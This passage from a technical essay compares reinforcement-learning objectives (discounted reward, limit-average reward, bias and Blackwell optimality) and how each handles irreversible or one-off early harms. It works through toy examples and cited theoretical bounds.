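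The jump also depends on the agent being unable to return from s_A. If it returned to s_0 with probability β on each step, it would spend an average of 1/α steps in s_0 and 1/β steps in s_A on each visit, so the gain would be β/(α + β). With β = 0.01, a leaving probability of α = 0.0001 gives a gain of about 0.99, and the gain rises smoothly to 1 as α falls to 0.

No choice of rewards lets discounted reward express the ordering. Let V_stay be the discounted score for never leaving and V_go the score for leaving on the first step, under any reward function and discount factor. For a policy that leaves with probability α on each step, the score works out as

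$$v(\alpha)=\frac{\alpha\,V_{\text{go}}+(1-\alpha)(1-\gamma)\,V_{\text{stay}}}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)(1-\gamma)}.$$

This is a weighted average of the two scores, and both weights are positive when α is strictly between 0 and 1. The ordering requires v(α) to equal V_go, which is possible only if V_stay equals V_go. But then the policy of never leaving is tied with the others, while the ordering requires it to be strictly better.

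Subramani and colleagues prove the result by a different argument, which also covers reward machines (reward functions with a finite memory of the past). Discounting puts nearly all the weight on a finite opening stretch of the run. If α is small enough, the agent will probably not leave during that stretch, so its discounted score must be close to the score for never leaving. The difference between the two scores vanishes as α tends to 0, so the discounted score cannot jump at α = 0. Since Proposition 3.7 shows the reverse for the two routes, neither objective is simply more expressive than the other.

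The ordering in Proposition 3.5 absolutely prohibits the irreversible step, because any fixed chance of taking it, repeated for ever, counts as complete failure. A designer might want that, but the ordering also doesn't reward caution. An agent that takes a trillion steps on average to leave scores the same as one that leaves immediately. Many training methods use policies that give every available action some positive probability, and here all such policies have a gain of 0. The objective therefore ranks a smaller risk above a larger one only when the smaller risk is exactly zero.

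## What does discounting see that the average misses, and what does it miss in turn?

Discounted reward gives the first step of a run a weight of 1, however long the run lasts, so a penalty on that step stays in the score in full. In the running example, the discounted scores of the two routes are

$$v_\gamma^{\text{upper}}=\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\dots=\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma},\qquad v_\gamma^{\text{lower}}=-100+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}.$$

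The upper route scores exactly 100 more at every discount factor, including 0, where only the first reward counts. If the penalty came on the second step, the gap would be 100γ, which is positive at every factor except 0.

Discounted reward also distinguishes between other policies with the same gain. At γ = 0.99, an agent that waits at Start before taking the upper route loses 1% of its score with each step it waits. An agent at Home that breaks a vase at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, losing 100 each time, scores about 631 less than one that leaves the vases alone.

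### Late costs and slow returns

Nearly all of that 631 comes from the early vases. Those from step 1,024 onwards contribute less than 0.01 in total, because their weights are tiny. At step 1,000 the weight is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043, so a penalty of 100 at that step lowers the score by only about 0.004. A discounting agent would accept that penalty in exchange for a reward of 0.01 now. At γ = 0.999 the same penalty lowers the score by about 37.

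The tiny weight is appropriate if the run really has a 1% chance of ending at every step, since 0.000043 is then the chance of reaching step 1,000. It also does no harm when the agent makes the choice at step 1,000, because the penalty and the rewards that follow all shrink by the same factor, so the best policy still avoids the penalty. Discounting changes the decision when the benefit comes early and the cost comes late, or the reverse.

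Suppose the agent can pay 10 now for an extra 0.01 on every later step. Under limit-average reward it accepts, as it accepts any finite cost for a permanent improvement. Under discounted reward, the purchase changes the score by

$$-10+0.01\,(\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=-10+\frac{0.01\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is positive when 0.01γ > 10(1 − γ), which means γ > 10/10.01, or about 0.999. For a cost C and an improvement δ, the condition is γ > C/(C + δ), or equivalently 1/(1 − γ) > C/δ + 1. The ratio C/δ is the number of steps the purchase takes to pay for itself, here 1,000, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.99 the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, so the improvement is worth 0.99 in total, less than the cost of 10, and the agent does not make the purchase.

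Discounting can also make an agent pass up a larger long-run reward because it is too far away. In *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Denis (2019) describes an agent that can stay where it is for a tiny reward ε per step, or walk H steps without reward to a place with a large reward per step. If the large reward is 1, walking is better only when γᴴ > ε, where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.01, γ must exceed 0.63 for a walk of 10 steps, 0.955 for 100 steps and 0.9954 for 1,000. Denis observes that researchers most often set γ at around 0.9, usually without giving a reason.

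A discount factor just above the threshold may not be enough in practice. With γ = 0.9955 and a walk of 1,000 steps, walking beats staying by only about 0.22, when scores can go up to 222. An algorithm that guarantees a policy within 1 point of the best could therefore return the policy of staying, which has a gain of 0.01, while walking has a gain of 1. Denis reports experiments in which algorithms with such guarantees fail in this way.

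### The average as a limit of discounted scores

The rescaled score, which is the discounted score multiplied by 1 − γ, approaches the gain as γ tends to 1. To see why, write A_N for the average of the first N rewards. Rearranging the discounted sum gives

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t=\sum_{N=1}^{\infty}w_N A_N,\qquad w_N=(1-\gamma)^2N\gamma^{N-1}.$$

The weights w_N add up to 1, so the rescaled score is an average of the averages A_N. As γ rises towards 1, the weight on each N goes to 0, and the weight as a whole shifts to ever larger N. So if A_N approaches the gain, the rescaled score does too. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) names the Hardy–Littlewood theorem as the link between the two objectives. For bounded rewards, the theorem also gives the converse, that the average has a limit if the rescaled score does.

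For the two routes the rescaled scores are as follows.

| Discount factor | Upper route | Lower route | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −9.19 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.9801 | −0.0199 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.1 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999998 | 0.999898 | 0.0001 |

These numbers are almost the same as the averages over 10, 100, 1,000 and a million steps. The gap between the routes' scores is 100(1 − γ), which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1 but is positive at every factor below 1. An agent that compares the routes at a fixed factor below 1 therefore picks the upper one, however close to 1 the factor is. If the designer instead takes the limit of each score before comparing them, both scores are 1 and the routes tie.

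Dewanto and Gallagher present a standard expansion that shows where the ranking goes. For the two routes it gives

$$v_\gamma^{\text{upper}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-2+(1-\gamma),\qquad v_\gamma^{\text{lower}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-102+(1-\gamma).$$

The numerator of the first term is the gain, and the constant is the bias, the total by which a policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its gain. After multiplying by 1 − γ, the gain remains as γ approaches 1, but the constant goes to zero, and so does the difference of 100.

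### How close to 1 must the factor be?

In any finite process, a designer can choose a discount factor γ close enough to 1 that an optimal policy reaches the highest possible gain and still avoids needless early losses. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor*, prove that every such process has a threshold, which they call the Blackwell discount factor. Above it, every policy that is optimal under discounted reward is also Blackwell-optimal, meaning that it stays optimal at all factors closer to 1. Such a policy is also average-optimal, because a rival with a higher gain would overtake it as γ approached 1.

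The proof uses the fact that a stationary policy's discounted score from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The score curves of two policies therefore either coincide or cross only finitely many times. A finite process has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a last crossing below γ = 1, after which their ranking never changes.

Before the last crossing, the ranking of one-off choices can change repeatedly as the discount factor rises. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the agent chooses once among three reward streams, each followed by 0 forever. The first stream pays 1 immediately. The second pays 0, 6 and −8, and the third pays 0, 8/3 and −16/9. Their discounted scores are 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first stream is best for factors below 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again above 1/2, though the third ties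 with it at exactly 3/4. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4. All three streams have a gain of 0, so limit-average reward ranks them equally. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show how to build a process with just two policies whose ranking flips at any chosen list of factors. The constant gap of 100 between the two routes is therefore particular to that example, where the routes differ only in the first reward.

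To use the threshold, a designer needs to know roughly where it is. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a bound for any process whose probabilities and rewards are fractions with a common denominator m. With n states and reward numerators no larger than R in size,

$$\gamma_{\text{bw}}<1-\frac{1}{2K^{K/2+2}(L+1)^{K}},\qquad K=2n-1,\quad L=2nR\,m^{2n}4^{n}.$$

For the four-state running example (n = 4, R = 100, m = 1), this guarantees that any discount factor above about 1 − 7 × 10⁻⁴³ is high enough. The true threshold is 0, since the upper route is better at every factor.

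Later work has tightened the guarantee enormously. The main bound of Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, gives 0.999994 for the same example. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, bring it down to 0.99975. They also repair a second set of bounds from the 2025 paper, which relied on a published theorem that lacked a necessary condition. Their own bound, for whole-number rewards up to W in size and probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, is

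$$\gamma_{\text{bw}}\le\frac{B}{B+1},\qquad B=4WM^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor}.$$

The bound still gets extremely close to 1 when chance is involved, and this is mostly unavoidable. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a process that works like a ladder. At the bottom, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or accept a negative reward to attempt the climb. Each rung succeeds with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the bottom. At the top it earns 1 per step forever. Under limit-average reward the agent always climbs, but under discounting it climbs only if the discount factor is close enough to 1. If each attempt gives a reward of −1, each rung succeeds one time in ten and the ladder has four rungs, the agent needs about 10,000 attempts on average, so the factor must exceed about 0.9999. With ten rungs the threshold is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁰.

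For 20 states, rewards up to 100 in size and probabilities in multiples of 0.1, the 2026 bound guarantees that a discount factor of about 1 − 7 × 10⁻²⁸ is enough. A ladder of that size has a true threshold above 1 − 5 × 10⁻²², so no future bound based on the same three quantities can guarantee a convenient factor. Processes without chance allow a lower factor if the designer wants only the highest gain, not Blackwell optimality. With 100 states and rewards up to 100, Allamigeon and colleagues' results guarantee that a factor of about 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ is enough.

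Computing time depends on the method. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that even with their extreme discount factor, linear programming can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem's description, because the number of digits in the factor stays manageable. Gaubert and colleagues note that the work required by the more common iterative methods grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which rules out factors this close to 1.

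### The case against discounting in unending tasks

Naik, Sutton and three colleagues reject this whole approach in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. Their argument concerns tasks with no natural end and agents that use function approximation, meaning a compact formula such as a neural network instead of a table listing an action for every state. They consider this the setting that matters for AI, because the world has too many states for a table.

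Researchers usually call a policy optimal under discounting if it scores at least as well as every other policy from every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can use any policy, but there may be none among the policies that a compact formula can represent. Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms that its network cannot distinguish. Pressing the red button gives a reward of 1 in the first room and 0 in the second, and pressing the green button does the opposite. Always pressing red is best from the first room, but always pressing green is best from the second. "The best policy the network can represent" is therefore undefined until someone decides how much weight to give each room.

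A natural choice is to weight each state by the share of time the agent spends there in the long run. Write d(s) for this share under a policy π. If an agent's state follows the distribution d at one step, it also follows d at the next, so in matrix form dP = d, and therefore dPᵗ = d for every t. The weighted average of the discounted values is then

$$\sum_s d(s)\,v_\gamma^\pi(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,dP^t r=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,dr=\frac{g_\pi}{1-\gamma},$$

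because dr, the one-step reward weighted by time spent, is the gain. As an illustration, let the agent circle for ever through Start, Upper and Home, which pay 0, 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 the discounted values of the three states are about 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69. Their mean is 3.33, which is the gain of 1/3 divided by 0.1.

Under this weighting, a policy's discounted reward is its average reward divided by 1 − γ, so discounted reward ranks policies exactly as limit-average reward does, whatever the discount factor γ. Naik and colleagues conclude that γ is a setting of the algorithm and not part of the objective, and cite section 10.4 of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) for this point.

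The weighting also discards one-off choices. In the original diagram, the loss of 100 appears only in the discounted value of Start, a transient state with a weight of 0. The identity therefore doesn't show that discounting itself ignores early choices.

Common algorithms such as Q-learning do not maximise this weighted average, so the discount factor still affects what they learn. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which the agent repeatedly returns to a single decision. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 later. If both loops take five steps and the 2 comes on the last step, going right has the higher gain, 0.4 against 0.2. But Q-learning learns to go right only when 2γ⁴ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.84. Below that, always going left has the higher discounted value from every state. Always going right still has the higher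 weighted average, because the two policies spend their time in different states and so weight the states differently.

### Measuring from the starting state

One reply is to score each policy by its discounted value from the starting state, or from the known distribution of starting states. Each policy then has a single score, so any two can be compared and any finite list has a best one. In the example with two rooms, pressing red is better if the agent starts in the first room 70% of the time. Subramani and colleagues compare objectives this way.

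Naik and colleagues consider this option and reject it. They argue that it gives "undue importance" to the early part of an agent's life, that an agent may never see its starting states again, and that a long-lived agent may spend its time in quite different ones. This is persuasive for a thermostat that will run for years. But for a designer worried about a one-off harm, the argument assumes what it needs to show, that the first steps deserve no special weight, when the agent may do the harm in those steps. Theorems about long-run frequencies can't settle whether the first steps deserve special weight, because that depends on what happens in them.

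Their other objection is practical. Raising γ towards 1 would recover average-optimal policies, but they say that most algorithms become unstable there, and that nobody can determine the critical factor in advance because it depends on the environment's unknown dynamics. The bounds of 2023 to 2026 partly solve the problem of unknown dynamics, since a designer can now compute a sufficient factor from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the denominator of the probabilities, without knowing the probabilities. Instability remains a problem because, as the ladder shows, the factor needed can be exponentially close to 1. As of late 2026, the mathematics is largely settled. Discounting from the start is a well-defined objective that takes early choices into account, but at the factors that algorithms can handle, it may sacrifice long-run reward.

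### Criteria that weigh both ends

Economists met the same problem when comparing streams of welfare across generations. Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, describes the two failures as dictatorships. A criterion makes the present a dictator if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is a date after which no change could reverse the ranking. It makes the future a dictator if changes to any finite number of generations never affect the ranking. Long-run averages make the future a dictator because they "ignore the welfare of any finite number of generations".

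Discounted reward falls under the first. Suppose γ = 0.99, no reward can exceed 100 in size, and from step 528 onwards the upper route instead pays −100 per step and the lower route +100. The upper route still has the higher discounted score, by a little less than 1, but limit-average reward would put the lower route ahead by 200 per step.

Chichilnisky gives the example that, at a discount rate of 5% a year, preventing the destruction of the Earth in 200 years would be worth no more than an apartment. That is too low for a 5% rate. World output was about $30 trillion a year at the time, and discounting one year's output over 200 years divides it by about 17,000, which leaves $1.7 billion. A rate near 10% would give the price of an apartment. Still, $1.7 billion is a very small value to put on preventing the Earth's destruction.

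Chichilnisky asks for a criterion that avoids both dictatorships, which she calls a "sustainable preference". In the economist Asheim's summary, it also gives each stream a numerical score and responds to the interests of every generation. Chichilnisky proves that such preferences exist and that neither discounted sums nor long-run averages qualify. Discounting at a very low rate can't in general reproduce them, and the difference is most striking for irreversible decisions.

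A simple way to give weight to both ends is to add the two objectives together. Krass, Filar and Sinha studied this for decision processes in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* (1992). In the normalised form that Liu and Filar (2001), in *Weighted Markov decision processes with perturbation*, describe, the score is

$$\lambda(1-\gamma)\,v_\gamma^\pi(s)+(1-\lambda)\,g_\pi(s),$$

where the designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1/2 and γ = 0.99, the upper route scores 0.99 and the lower route 0.49. Late permanent harm counts as well. If the agent leaves Home for Pit at step 1,000 and stays there, the discounted term hardly changes, but the average term brings the score down by 0.5. A late penalty that the agent incurs only once still slips through. A loss of 100 at step 1,000 lowers the score by about 0.00002, because the discounted term gives it almost no weight and the average term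 gives it none.

Adding the objectives also changes what good policies look like. In the process with the left and right loops, when λ = 1/2 and γ = 1/2, the discounted term favours left and the average term favours right.

| Policy | Weighted score |
|---|---|
| Always right | 0.232 |
| Always left | 0.358 |
| Left once, then always right | 0.4510 |
| Left twice, then always right | 0.4578 |
| Left for a very long time, then always right | just under 0.4581 |

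The discounted term depends almost entirely on the first few laps, and the average term depends only on what the agent does in the long run, so the agent scores higher by going left early and right later. A stationary policy can't make this switch, and choosing at random doesn't help here because any fixed probability of going right gives a score between 0.232 and 0.358.

No policy in this process is optimal. Going left one more time before switching always raises the score slightly, but never switching lowers it to 0.358. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, report that Krass, Filar and Sinha proved the best general result available. They showed that, for any tolerance, some policy comes within that tolerance of the best score that policies can approach, and becomes stationary after a certain step. The agent therefore has to count the steps since the start. If it restarted the calculation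 at every visit to the decision, it would go left each time, planning to switch later, and would end up with the gain of always going left.

Feinberg and Shwartz consider it more natural to combine two discounted sums, one with a factor close to 1. With finitely many states and actions, this combination always has an optimal policy, and algorithms exist to compute one. In Chichilnisky's terms, however, it is still a dictatorship of the present, because the weights in both sums approach zero over time.

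## Which finer criteria separate policies with the same average?

A designer can keep limit-average reward as the main objective and use a second measure only to break ties. Control engineers have reason to want one because starting up a plant costs money. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024) object in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* that averaging "makes the transients of the system irrelevant", where transients are what the system does before it settles. Kordabad, Zanon and Gros (2022) make the same objection in *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control*.

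Reinhardt and colleagues use a simplified energy store as an example. At each step, its operator can buy energy for 2 per unit or sell it for 1, while local supply and demand randomly change the amount stored. An operator who starts with a full store can sell that energy only once, so starting full gives no higher limit-average reward than starting empty. Both groups of engineers present bias as the alternative.

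### Bias

The bias of a policy is the expected total by which its rewards exceed or fall short of its own gain:

$$b_\pi(s)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big(r_t-g_\pi(s_t)\big)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right].$$

Both routes in the running example have a gain of 1, so we subtract 1 from every reward. The upper route then gives −1, −1, 0, 0, ..., which adds up to −2, and the lower route gives −101, −1, 0, 0, ..., which adds up to −102, recovering the difference of 100. On a graph of total reward against the number of steps N, the total approaches a straight line whose slope is the gain and whose intercept is the bias. For the two routes, these lines are N − 2 and N − 102.

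Bias also counts late penalties in full. If an agent at Home breaks a vase at step 1,000 and loses 100, its bias falls by 100, whereas its discounted score at γ = 0.99 falls by only about 0.004. Each step of waiting at Start also lowers the bias by 1, so an agent that waits T steps and then takes the upper route has a bias of −(T + 2).

The limit in the formula may not exist when rewards repeat in a cycle. For the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, ..., the gain is 1 and the running total of reward minus gain is 1, 0, 1, 0, .... *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) therefore defines bias as the long-run average of this running total, which is 1/2 here. The rewards 0, 2, 0, 2, ... have the same gain but a bias of −1/2.

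Bias alone would be a poor objective because it measures each policy against that policy's own gain. An agent that waits at Start forever has a gain of 0, but its bias of 0 is higher than the upper route's bias of −2. A bias-optimal policy is therefore one with the highest bias among the policies that have the highest possible gain. Denis notes that every finite process has such a policy.

### Bias inside the discounted score

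Discounted reward contains both numbers. To see this, split each expected reward into the gain and the difference from the gain:

$$v_\gamma^\pi(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t g_\pi(s)+\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_t-g_\pi(s_t)\big].$$

The split works even if the run may end in different recurrent classes, because the expected value of g_π(s_t) equals g_π(s) at every step. The first sum is g_π(s)/(1 − γ). In the second sum the weights γᵗ all approach 1 as γ rises, so the sum approaches the bias. This gives

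$$v_\gamma^\pi(s)=\frac{g_\pi(s)}{1-\gamma}+b_\pi(s)+e_\pi(s,\gamma),\qquad e_\pi(s,\gamma)\to 0\ \text{ as }\ \gamma\to 1.$$

For the upper route the three terms are 1/(1 − γ), −2 and 1 − γ.

The gain term dominates at the discount factors that suit long-lived machines. Reinhardt and colleagues consider a plant that acts once an hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. If its chance of failing is the same every hour, the matching discount factor is about 0.999998. At that factor, a gain of 1 contributes about 491,000 to the score, so the difference of 100 between the two routes is about 0.02% of the total.

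### Veinott's sequence of criteria

The vanishing term also has a structure. For γ close enough to 1, the whole score is a series in powers of 1 − γ:

$$v_\gamma^\pi(s)=\frac{g_\pi(s)}{1-\gamma}+b_\pi(s)+c_1(1-\gamma)+c_2(1-\gamma)^2+\dots$$

In 1969 the operations researcher Arthur Veinott turned these coefficients into a sequence of criteria. In Dewanto and Gallagher's statement, a policy π* is n-discount optimal, for n = −1, 0, 1, ..., if for every starting state s and every rival policy π

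$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\frac{v_\gamma^{\pi^*}(s)-v_\gamma^{\pi}(s)}{(1-\gamma)^n}\ge 0.$$

With n = −1, the formula multiplies the difference in scores by 1 − γ, which leaves only the difference in gain. With n = 0, it leaves the difference in scores unchanged, and this goes to plus or minus infinity if the gains differ and to the difference in bias if they are equal. With n = 1, it divides by 1 − γ, which magnifies the difference enough to show c₁ when both gain and bias tie. Each criterion is therefore a lexicographic comparison, in which the first coefficient that differs determines the order, just as the first differing letter determines the order of two words in a dictionary.

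In the simplest tie that bias cannot break, one stream gives a reward of 1 now, the other gives it one step later, and neither gives any other reward. Both streams have a gain of 0 and a bias of 1. Their discounted scores are 1 and γ. Since γ = 1 − (1 − γ), the scores first differ in c₁.

| Reward stream | Gain | Bias | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, ... (upper route) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
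| −100, 0, 1, 1, 1, ... (lower route) | 1 | −102 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, ... | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0, ... | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, −2, 1, 0, 0, ... | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, ... | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows also tie on c₁. The discounted score of 1, −2, 1 is 1 − 2γ + γ², or (1 − γ)², so an agent would prefer those three rewards to nothing only because of c₂.

Boone and Tuynman's definition of the higher orders gives some intuition for c₁. They treat minus the bias of the current state as a reward and compute the bias of that reward. An uncollected reward then counts against the policy at every step until the agent collects it. The reward of 1 counts against the policy for one step if it comes now and for two steps if it comes later, which explains the difference of 1.

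A one-off choice can produce this kind of tie in an unending task. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) describes an agent that chooses between two loops each time it returns to a central state. Loop A gives rewards of 2 and then 0, and loop B gives 0 and then 2. From the central state, always taking A has a bias of 1/2 and always taking B has a bias of −1/2, so bias separates these two policies. But an agent that takes B once and then always takes A also has a bias of 1/2. Its first reward of 2 arrives one step later than if it had always taken A, and this delay changes c₁ but not the average or the bias.

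### Blackwell optimality

When γ is close enough to 1, the first coefficient that differs determines which of two policies has the higher discounted score. A policy that is n-discount optimal for every n therefore wins or ties at all sufficiently high discount factors. This is Blackwell optimality: π* is Blackwell-optimal if there is some γ̄ < 1 such that

$$v_\gamma^{\pi^*}(s)\ge v_\gamma^{\pi}(s)\quad\text{for all }\gamma\in[\bar\gamma,1),\text{ all policies }\pi\text{ and all states }s.$$

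Checking finitely many coefficients is enough. Veinott showed that in a process with |S| states, n-discount optimality with n = |S| implies Blackwell optimality. Dewanto and Gallagher report a later refinement that lowers n to |S| minus the number of recurrent classes under the Blackwell-optimal policy. The running example has four states and one recurrent class, so n = 3 is enough, and the comparison ends after the gain, the bias and three more coefficients. In deterministic processes, according to Allamigeon and colleagues, the number of terms needs to grow only in proportion to √(|S|(1 + log W)), where W bounds the absolute value of the integer rewards. The size of the rewards matters because a difference can first appear at a later coefficient only if the stream has more steps or larger rewards. For example, the stream 1, −3, 3, −1 has a score of (1 − γ)³, so it ties with doing nothing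 until c₃.

Comparing policies on the full sequence of coefficients leaves very few ties. If two policies agree on every coefficient, their discounted scores are equal at every γ close to 1. Two power series in γ can be equal over that range only if they match term by term, so the policies must have the same expected reward at every step. The agent that smashes a unique vase on its way to Home without penalty still ties with one that spares it. Their reward streams are identical, so no criterion based on expected rewards could separate them.

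### Comparing totals directly

The overtaking criterion compares reward streams without a discount factor. One stream is at least as good as another if, for any positive amount, however small, its N-step total is eventually never more than that amount below the other's. The upper route's total is exactly 100 higher than the lower route's at every N, so the upper route ranks higher.

However, the policy with the higher running total may keep changing. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems* (Jonsson, 2017) gives an example in which the agent makes one choice and then alternates between two states forever. One option yields rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0, .... The other adds a reward c at the start, giving c, 2, 0, 2, 0, .... With c = 0.5, the running totals are as follows.

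| Steps | Total, first option | Total, second option | Difference | Average of the differences so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The difference alternates between 2 − c and −c, so for any c between 0 and 2 neither option overtakes the other, and the criterion does not rank them. Growth economists often use a weaker version, which accepts a policy if no other policy overtakes it. Here that version accepts both options, so it does not help choose between them.

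Veinott's remedy was to average the differences. In the example, this average tends to 1 − c, so the first option is better when c is below 1 and the second is better when c is above 1. This makes sense because the second option is the first delayed by one step, with c as compensation. The stream averages 1 per step, so the compensation matches the loss from the delay when c is 1.

Denardo and Miller (1968), in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*, proved that every finite process has a stationary policy that is optimal under averaged totals. Lippman (1969), in *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming*, then showed that in such processes a policy is optimal under this criterion exactly when it is 0-discount optimal, or equivalently bias-optimal. The equivalence holds because a policy's N-step total is roughly N times its gain, plus its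 bias and an oscillation that averages out. If two policies have equal gains, the averaged difference in their totals therefore tends to the difference in their biases. Flynn (1976), in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, showed that the equivalence fails in some processes with infinitely many states.

Jonsson's main result is a reason to think that bias is more than a convenient patch. He lists five conditions that a ranking of reward streams might meet:

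- Raising the reward at any one step makes a stream better.
- Swapping the rewards at two steps makes no difference.
- If one stream has the better ranking whenever both are cut off at a late enough step, it is at least as good overall.
- Putting the same reward in front of two streams does not change their ranking.
- Adding the same stream to both does not change it either.

Limit-average reward violates the first condition because it ignores an improvement at a single step. Jonsson proves that if a ranking meets all five conditions, any stationary policy it ranks at least as high as every other stationary policy is also optimal among stationary policies under averaged totals.

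The swap condition is the debatable one, because it treats a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 later as equally good. This rules out Veinott's criteria beyond bias. A designer who thinks timing has no value in itself can stop at bias. Reinhardt and colleagues think present benefits usually deserve more weight than future ones, so they prefer discounting. Adding c₁ would satisfy them only in part, because it ranks the earlier reward higher only when gain and bias tie.

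### How much a tie-breaker can achieve

The two original routes always have equal gains, so comparing their biases fully solves the problem of choosing between them. The same is true of any recoverable one-off choice.

The repair fails when the routes lead to places with slightly different average rewards. Suppose the lower route leads to a room that gives a reward of 1.001 per step, while the upper route still leads to Home. The lower route now has the higher gain, so bias and all the later coefficients are irrelevant, and every Blackwell-optimal policy takes the lower route, however large the one-time loss. Boone and Tuynman call gain optimality "often too asymptotic", and all the finer criteria share this defect because they rank policies by gain first.

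Boone and Tuynman's example shows that a small change in reward can break an exact tie and change which policy is best. Staying in room 1 gives a reward of 2 per step, and staying in room 2 gives 2 + θ. Moving from room 2 to room 1 gives 3, and moving the other way gives 0. If θ is exactly 0, the bias-optimal policy is to settle in room 1. If θ is 0.001, the best policy is to settle in room 2, although an agent that starts there needs 1,000 steps to catch up with one that takes the 3 and leaves. An agent that estimates θ from noisy rewards can never establish that it is exactly 0, so it can never be certain that it should use bias to choose between the policies.

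In general, no single real-valued score can reproduce a lexicographic rule's ranking. Suppose Home has an idle action with reward 0, and the agent works there for a reward of 1 with probability q at each step. Its gain is q, and its bias from Start is −2q by the upper route and −100 − 2q by the lower. For every q, a score that matched the ranking would have to be higher for the upper route than for the lower, which leaves an interval between the two scores. Intervals for different values of q could not overlap, because a higher q always ranks higher, so each interval would contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more values of q between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score exists. With only finitely many policies, the designer can number them from worst to best and use those numbers as the score. The difficulty arises for rankings that include random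 policies, as Subramani and colleagues' policy orderings do.

A designer who wants a single number can instead add a small multiple of the bias to the gain. Discounting already does almost exactly this. Multiplying the expansion by 1 − γ gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,v_\gamma^\pi(s)=g_\pi(s)+(1-\gamma)\,b_\pi(s)+(1-\gamma)\,e_\pi(s,\gamma),$$

so 1 − γ acts as an exchange rate between one-off amounts and permanent ones. At γ = 0.999 a single loss of 100 weighs as much as a permanent loss of about 0.1 per step, and at γ = 0.99999 as much as about 0.001 per step. Blackwell optimality corresponds to letting the exchange rate fall to zero, which is why no finite loss can then outweigh a permanent improvement.

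## Can learning algorithms find policies that also do well early on?

A designer who knows the rewards and transition probabilities can use bias and its refinements to single out a best policy. A learning agent has to estimate the rewards and probabilities from experience. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (1996), Sridhar Mahadevan compared the average-reward algorithms of the time. Several were proven to find gain-optimal policies, but none could reliably find the bias-optimal ones among them.

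Exact ties cause much of the difficulty, because noisy estimates of two equal gains almost never match. Suppose an agent estimates the gain at 0.9998 by the upper route and 1.0003 by the lower one. A strict comparison then favours the lower route, regardless of the loss of 100. Mahadevan also proposed a form of Q-learning that estimates gain, bias and the next coefficient together, but noted that the standard convergence guarantee does not cover the nested equations for these quantities.

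### Gain first, then bias

In *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) optimise the gain until it seems to have converged, then optimise the bias. A policy gradient method adjusts the parameters of a randomised policy in small steps, each in a direction that raises the policy's score. While optimising the bias, their method adds a logarithmic barrier to the score, a term that falls towards minus infinity as the gain drops towards the lowest permitted value. The barrier prevents the algorithm from giving up gain in exchange for bias.

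In the running example, let p be the probability of taking the upper route. The gain is 1 for every p, so its slope is zero and the first stage doesn't change p. The bias is −102 + 100p, with a slope of 100, so the second stage increases p towards 1.

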